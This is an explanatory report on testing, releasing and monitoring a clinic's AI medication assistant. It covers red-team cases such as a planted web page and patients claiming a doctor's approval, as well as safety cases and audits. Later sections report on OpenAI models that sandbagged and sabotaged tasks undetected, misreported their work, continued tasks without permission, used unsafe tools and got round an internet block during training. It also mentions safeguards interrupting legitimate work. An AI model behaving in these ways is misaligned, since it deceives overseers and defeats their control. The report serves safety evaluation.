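The comparison also changes two things at once, because OMVV both chooses between verifiers and uses agreement among samples. The agreement may account for much of the gain. On MATH, the weak verifiers gave even wrong answers an average raw score of 0.83 to 0.84, so a high score alone was weak evidence that an answer was correct. GPT-4o served as the oracle for MATH and TriviaQA, and its mistakes would distort the rates measured on those datasets.

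The savings may not carry over to a clinic either. On three of the four datasets, the 3B verifier alone called the oracle less often than OMVV did, and OMVV was cheaper only because its weak checks cost less. If a check costs 2p and a pharmacist's review costs £4, the reviews would make up almost the whole bill. OMVV could then cost more than a single good verifier, although it would let fewer errors through.

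### Checks that miss different errors

When two checks each miss 20 percent of wrong answers, the share that both miss runs from 4 percent for independent misses to 20 percent for identical ones. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the misses, it is

$$0.2^2 + \rho \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16\rho.$$

Hossain and colleagues measured how strongly recent models' errors were correlated when the models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. If the clinic's two checks had errors that strongly correlated, 13 of 100 wrong answers would get past both.

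Using a second model from another company didn't reduce the correlation between errors, which averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, which would leave about 5 of the 100 wrong answers.

A panel with more independent judges isn't always more accurate, though. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok, because the small models made many more mistakes. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

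Agreement among models is therefore a poor reason to skip the pharmacist's review. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that unanimous verdicts from nine judges were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Cleverer vote weighting recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct labels.

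The weaknesses of a guideline lookup and a confidence score overlap less. The confidence score fails when the model has learned something false, and the lookup fails when the source is wrong or the claim has lost a qualifier such as "at any dose". Requiring an answer to pass both checks catches more errors but holds up more right answers. If each check wrongly stops 5 percent of right answers, independently, the two together stop about 88 of 900 instead of 45. Sending the additional 43 to the pharmacist would cost £172, less than three wrong answers reaching patients would cost.

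### What a red-team finding changes

Suppose a red-teamer plants a web page claiming that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and the assistant repeats the claim. The lookup marks the claim as supported, and five sampled answers all agree because the model read the same page each time. Both checks miss the error, although they usually fail on different answers. Raising the score threshold wouldn't help, since the false answer could score 0.99.

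The clinic needs a check that doesn't depend on that page. It could accept evidence about drug interactions only from its own library of guidelines, or have the assistant also answer without searching and send the question to the pharmacist if the two answers differ.

Other findings call for a stricter threshold, but perhaps only for some questions. Suppose red-teamers find that the assistant often gives in when a patient claims that a doctor approved the ibuprofen. Among its 710 accepted answers, the clinic finds 30 that were given after such a claim, and 6 of those answers are wrong. Having the pharmacist review all 30 would cost £120 and prevent £480 of harm. Raising the threshold for every question might instead send the pharmacist 200 more answers and catch 8 errors, which would cost £800 and prevent £640 of harm.

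The clinic should keep red-team prompts out of the stream used to adjust its thresholds. Attacks are far more common in a red-team test than in ordinary use, so the resulting errors would raise the upper threshold and send the pharmacist many answers that don't need review.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The calculations so far treat the pharmacist as an oracle. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give a formula for the reliability of a system whose reviewer is fallible:

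$$\text{reliability} = c\,a + (1-c)\,h,$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that the system accepts without review, $a$ is their accuracy, and $h$ is the share of the remaining cases that the reviewer gets right. Suppose the clinic accepts the same 710 answers, 696 of them right, and sends the other 290 to the pharmacist.

| Pharmacist right on | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% of referred cases | 986 |
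| 90% | 957 |
| 70% | 899 |

The assistant alone would get 900 right. It was right on 204 of the 290 referred answers, so a pharmacist who gets fewer than 70 percent of them right makes the system worse. Questions that are hard for the assistant may also be hard for the pharmacist, so the pharmacist's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to $h$.

Chatrath and colleagues applied the formula to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits, such as deciding whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. To qualify at a reliability target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6 percent, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

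But no clinician reviewed the referred cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent right, so no system in the study could exceed 90 percent reliability. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built a cascade in which a small model passes difficult questions to a larger one, which can pass them to a person. They made the even more generous assumption that the person is always right.

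Over 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower combined penalty for errors, computing and referrals than either model alone on three of four datasets, but showed no clear gain on US medical exam questions. On easy science questions, having the larger model check the small one's answers improved accuracy by 118 percent more per unit of extra computing than replacing the small model outright. On the medical exam, the improvement was 5.6 percent, with a standard error of 9.7. The models were small Llama versions that are now old, but a cascade built on newer ones would still depend on how well its cheap check works on medical questions.

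Human reviewers are unlikely to catch every error, since engineers missed flaws in SWE-bench Verified and experienced fact-checkers disagreed with one another. The clinic can't infer a pharmacist's catch rate from either case, so it has to measure the rate itself. It could add 20 answers with known errors to the normal queue without telling the pharmacist which they are. If the pharmacist caught 16, the catch rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 56 to 94 percent.

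Workload could lower that rate. At five minutes each, 250 reviews take about 21 hours. One pharmacist with a seven-hour shift would have less than two minutes for each, and the clinic could plant errors to check whether rushing makes reviews worse. A clinic with time for only 84 careful reviews should start with answers that score near 0.80, where a review saves the most, £12 compared with the next cheapest action. It should accept unreviewed answers that score above 0.80 and reject those that score below.

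A reviewer may also rely too much on the assistant. For example, seeing a score of 97 percent may raise a pharmacist's trust in an answer, as citations do for patients. That would distort the thresholds as well as the individual reviews. Suppose the pharmacist catches every error in the middle range but only half of the errors in audited high-scoring answers. The update rule would then settle at a false-accept rate of 18 percent instead of the intended 10, while the clinic's records would still show 10.

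Hiding the score from the pharmacist removes that cue. The clinic could also ask the pharmacist to write a recommendation before seeing the assistant's, which takes longer but makes it harder to just go along with the assistant's answer. None of these studies compared such designs, so a clinic would need to plant errors under each one and see where pharmacists catch more of them.

A second pharmacist might add more than another model judge. In Kohli's study of nine model judges, the human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three main datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. That difference somewhat overstates the human advantage, because the annotators' majority vote defined the right answer, so they could never all be wrong at once.

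Review becomes harder to test when the assistant is an agent that updates patients' records. If the pharmacist only checks finished work, the clinic can save the agent's runs and calculate the results under many different thresholds. But if the pharmacist can step in during a task, each intervention changes what the agent does next, so the clinic has to run or simulate the whole task again for every rule it wants to compare.

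## Using the evidence to decide on release

After testing its medical assistant, the clinic can release it, release it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. The best choice depends on how likely the assistant is to be unsafe and how serious each possible mistake would be.

### The release threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant is unsafe, $H$ the cost of releasing an unsafe assistant and $D$ the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release has an expected cost of $pH$ and delay has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$, so release is cheaper when

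$$pH < (1-p)D \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{D}{D+H}.$$

Suppose an unsafe assistant gives harmful answers to 1 percent of questions about drug interactions, and an acceptable one to 0.5 percent. The clinic estimates that releasing an unsafe assistant would do £500,000 of harm before anyone noticed, and that delaying an acceptable one by three months would cost £20,000. The clinic should release the assistant only if the probability $p$ that it is unsafe is below 20,000 ÷ 520,000, or 3.8 percent.

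Before testing, the clinic puts $p$ at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. A clean result on 520 independent prompts divides those odds by 13.7 and lowers $p$ to 1.8 percent, which is low enough for release. But if the prompts are rewordings of one another, equivalent to 153 independent ones, the same result divides the odds by only 2.2 and leaves $p$ at 10.4 percent, which is too high.

The clinic could also release the assistant but have a pharmacist approve every answer about blood thinners. Suppose this costs £10,000 over the three months and prevents 90 percent of the harm.

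| Decision | Expected cost | $p$ = 1.8% | $p$ = 10.4% | $p$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | £500,000 × $p$ | £9,000 | £52,000 | £150,000 |
| Restrict | £10,000 + £50,000 × $p$ | £10,900 | £15,200 | £25,000 |
| Delay | £20,000 × (1 − $p$) | £19,640 | £17,920 | £14,000 |

Full release has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is below 2.2 percent, restriction when it is between 2.2 and 14.3 percent, and delay when it is above 14.3 percent. Delay is useful only if the clinic spends the time on repairs or better tests. If $p$ starts at 20 percent, the clinic would need 476 independent prompts without a failure to justify full release. If neither repairs nor tests are likely to bring $p$ down far enough, the clinic should withhold the assistant.

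The costs are harder to estimate than the probabilities. Patients suffer most of the harm, while the clinic pays for the delay. If the clinic counted the harm as only the £50,000 it expected to pay in compensation, the highest $p$ at which it preferred release to delay would rise from 3.8 to 29 percent. An outside reviewer therefore needs to see the assumed costs as well as the test results.

### A safety case for the assistant

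In a safety case, the clinic writes down why it believes the assistant is safe enough, so that others can check the argument for mistakes. The clinic might claim that when adults there ask about painkillers and warfarin, fewer than 2 percent of the assistant's answers are harmful.

| Evidence | Result | Assumptions linking it to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Pharmacists found no harmful answers among 300 that had passed the guideline check, so the upper bound is 1%. | The guideline is right, and pharmacists recognise harmful answers. |
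| Red teaming | Testers saw no harmful answers to 520 prompts from 21 templates, so the upper bound is roughly 2%. Blind campaigns found a planted fault 9 times out of 10. | The prompts resemble patients' questions, and real faults are as easy to find as the planted one. |
| Uncertainty estimates | Of 710 answers with confidence above 0.95, 98% were right. | New questions resemble the labelled ones, and the labels are right. |

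The clinic releases only answers that pass the guideline check and score above 0.95, and a pharmacist reviews the rest. The argument also depends on the pharmacist catching harmful answers.

The three kinds of evidence are less independent than they look. Pharmacists who share a misconception about paracetamol will miss the same error when they check the grounded answers, label the confidence data and review uncertain answers.

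The clinic should decide in advance what finding would invalidate the case for release. Suppose a red-teamer discovers that the assistant calls ibuprofen safe more than half the time when patients write "my blood thinner" instead of "warfarin", and that these answers pass both checks. If one patient in ten writes that, more than 5 percent of answers are harmful and the claim is false. The 520 clean results don't change this, because they all came from prompts that said "warfarin".

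Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it once someone connects the model to tools. The clinic's safety case therefore has to cover the assistant together with its filters, tools and pharmacists, even if the supplier has already tested the model.

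### Why OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, explains how test results changed the company's plans. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal.

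Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

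The company then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. It also warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. In one set of tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If refusals were the only defence and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access.

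Astra never failed the honeypot test. OpenAI first reported a 56 percent failure rate for Sol on the same test, but OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 percent. The figures may come from different versions of the test, but the difference makes it harder to say how much Astra improved on Sol.

Other evidence counted against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it regards good behaviour by the model as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one. But OpenAI's evidence of good behaviour comes mainly from tests, and a model that can underperform undetected could distort some of them.

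### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Press reports are the main source for why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had cancelled an October release, and other outlets repeated its interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

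The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains. Jain said it was hard to make a model persistent without also making it overstep its limits. These articles give no failure rates or pass mark, so readers can't tell how far the model fell short.

OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

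OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the same day. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its finding that the two new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. The new models were also easier to jailbreak at first, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened the default cyber restrictions, which made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

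OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because the model reported its work inaccurately, and GPT-6.2 has a related weakness. GPT-6.2 may still report its work more accurately than GPT-6.1 did, or OpenAI may have accepted more risk with GPT-6.2. Published results for both models on the same test would help distinguish these explanations.

In November, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that only vetted customers can use it, and by default only from approved networks. A few security teams can therefore get help with advanced cyber requests that the public model refuses.

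### Who checks the evidence

OpenAI ran most of these tests and decided whether its own models had passed. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra includes outside evaluations by the UK's AISI and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, but OpenAI still made the final decision.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors examine how a company governs and protects its systems, as well as how its models behave. Their proposal has four levels of assurance.

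| Level | Length | Typical access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Available |
| 2. Moderate | Months or longer | Some access to internals, full safety cases and staff interviews | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Possibly early 2027 |
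| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

Auditors at the two lower levels can find honest errors but would probably miss deliberate deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits.

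Most outside evaluators had much less access than this in December 2025. They could use a model only as an ordinary customer could, and most assessments covered a single point in time. Access affects what evaluators find. Seth and Sankarapu cite a blind exercise in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals were much better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the data.

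Evaluators also depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues warn about auditors who rely on a few large clients, citing Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts passed audits before the companies collapsed. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo, and might gain from a larger market for audits, but the accounting scandals are still good evidence that paying an auditor can compromise the audit.

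Government institutes don't need the companies' money, but they have trouble hiring and keeping enough experts. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors under government supervision.

Another option is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see more, but their independence depends partly on who pays them and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

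### What the rules require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. These duties do not apply to a clinic that only uses such a model.

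California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports. An earlier bill, SB-1047, would have required third parties to assess safety, but the governor vetoed it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB-53 kept the earlier bill's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying what companies claim.

Researchers compared seven sets of rules and guidelines with the access that outside evaluators had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Each of the seven involved at least one kind of claim that evaluators could not check. The researchers rated Article 55 as partly checkable if developers give evaluators secure access, and SB-53 as needing access that evaluators did not have. These ratings depend partly on the researchers' judgement of how much access evaluators should normally get.

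On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, so ignoring it would break no law.

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2), published on August 7, describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data about the qualities the organisation wants to measure. For the clinic, an event might be a red-team exercise, and one quality might be how reliably the assistant warns about drug interactions.

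A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights supports the decision to start with goals, because an organisation can become good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. The clinic, for example, could fill in every form about the accuracy of the assistant's citations but never test whether patients understand its warnings.

### What to test again after a change

The evidence in a safety case applies only to the system that the clinic tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. Even a small change, such as a looser filter or a new tool, can make an old result misleading.

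| Change | Evidence affected | What the clinic should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | All of it | The whole safety case, including the verifier's error rates |
| The assistant gains access to patients' records | Red teaming | Attacks that use the new access, with a threat model for data theft |
| A new guideline comes out | Grounding and answer labels | Every check that relied on the revised passages |
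| The clinic opens a children's ward | Red teaming and confidence scores | Tests with parents' questions, and new labelled answers |
| Staff rewrite the hidden instructions | Red teaming and confidence scores | Earlier attacks, new variations and some ordinary questions |

Developers already repeat many tests for new versions. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results for a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on jailbreaks, health questions, hallucinations and compliance with restrictions. The clinic can use such results to decide what to examine first, but these tests do not cover its own guidelines, filters or patients.

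A clinic may also have to revisit its decision even when the assistant has not changed. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly. Anyone who chose Astra for its HealthBench score in the first 19 days after release relied on the wrong figures.

### What monitoring can catch

Monitoring after release covers real patients' questions, which no test set fully represents. It works best for common failures. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers a day and a pharmacist checks 100 random ones each week. If 3 percent of answers are harmful, the pharmacist has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one in the first week. If the rate is 0.1 percent, finding the first will take ten weeks on average, and by then about 70 patients will have received harmful answers.

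The clinic can find a known danger faster by searching for it. Software could immediately flag every answer that recommends ibuprofen to someone whose record lists warfarin, but it would miss the false advice about paracetamol. Patients' complaints may reveal other problems, but only when patients realise the advice was wrong.

Agents need faster monitoring because they can act before anyone reads their output. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and its safeguards can stop actions that look unauthorised, but detection can still come too late. In September, an OpenAI research model got round a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later.

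The clinic should therefore decide before release who can switch the assistant off and under what conditions. For example, after a single confirmed answer that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, the clinic could send every answer about blood thinners to a pharmacist while it investigates. Waiting for a reliable estimate of the failure rate would expose more patients to the same mistake.
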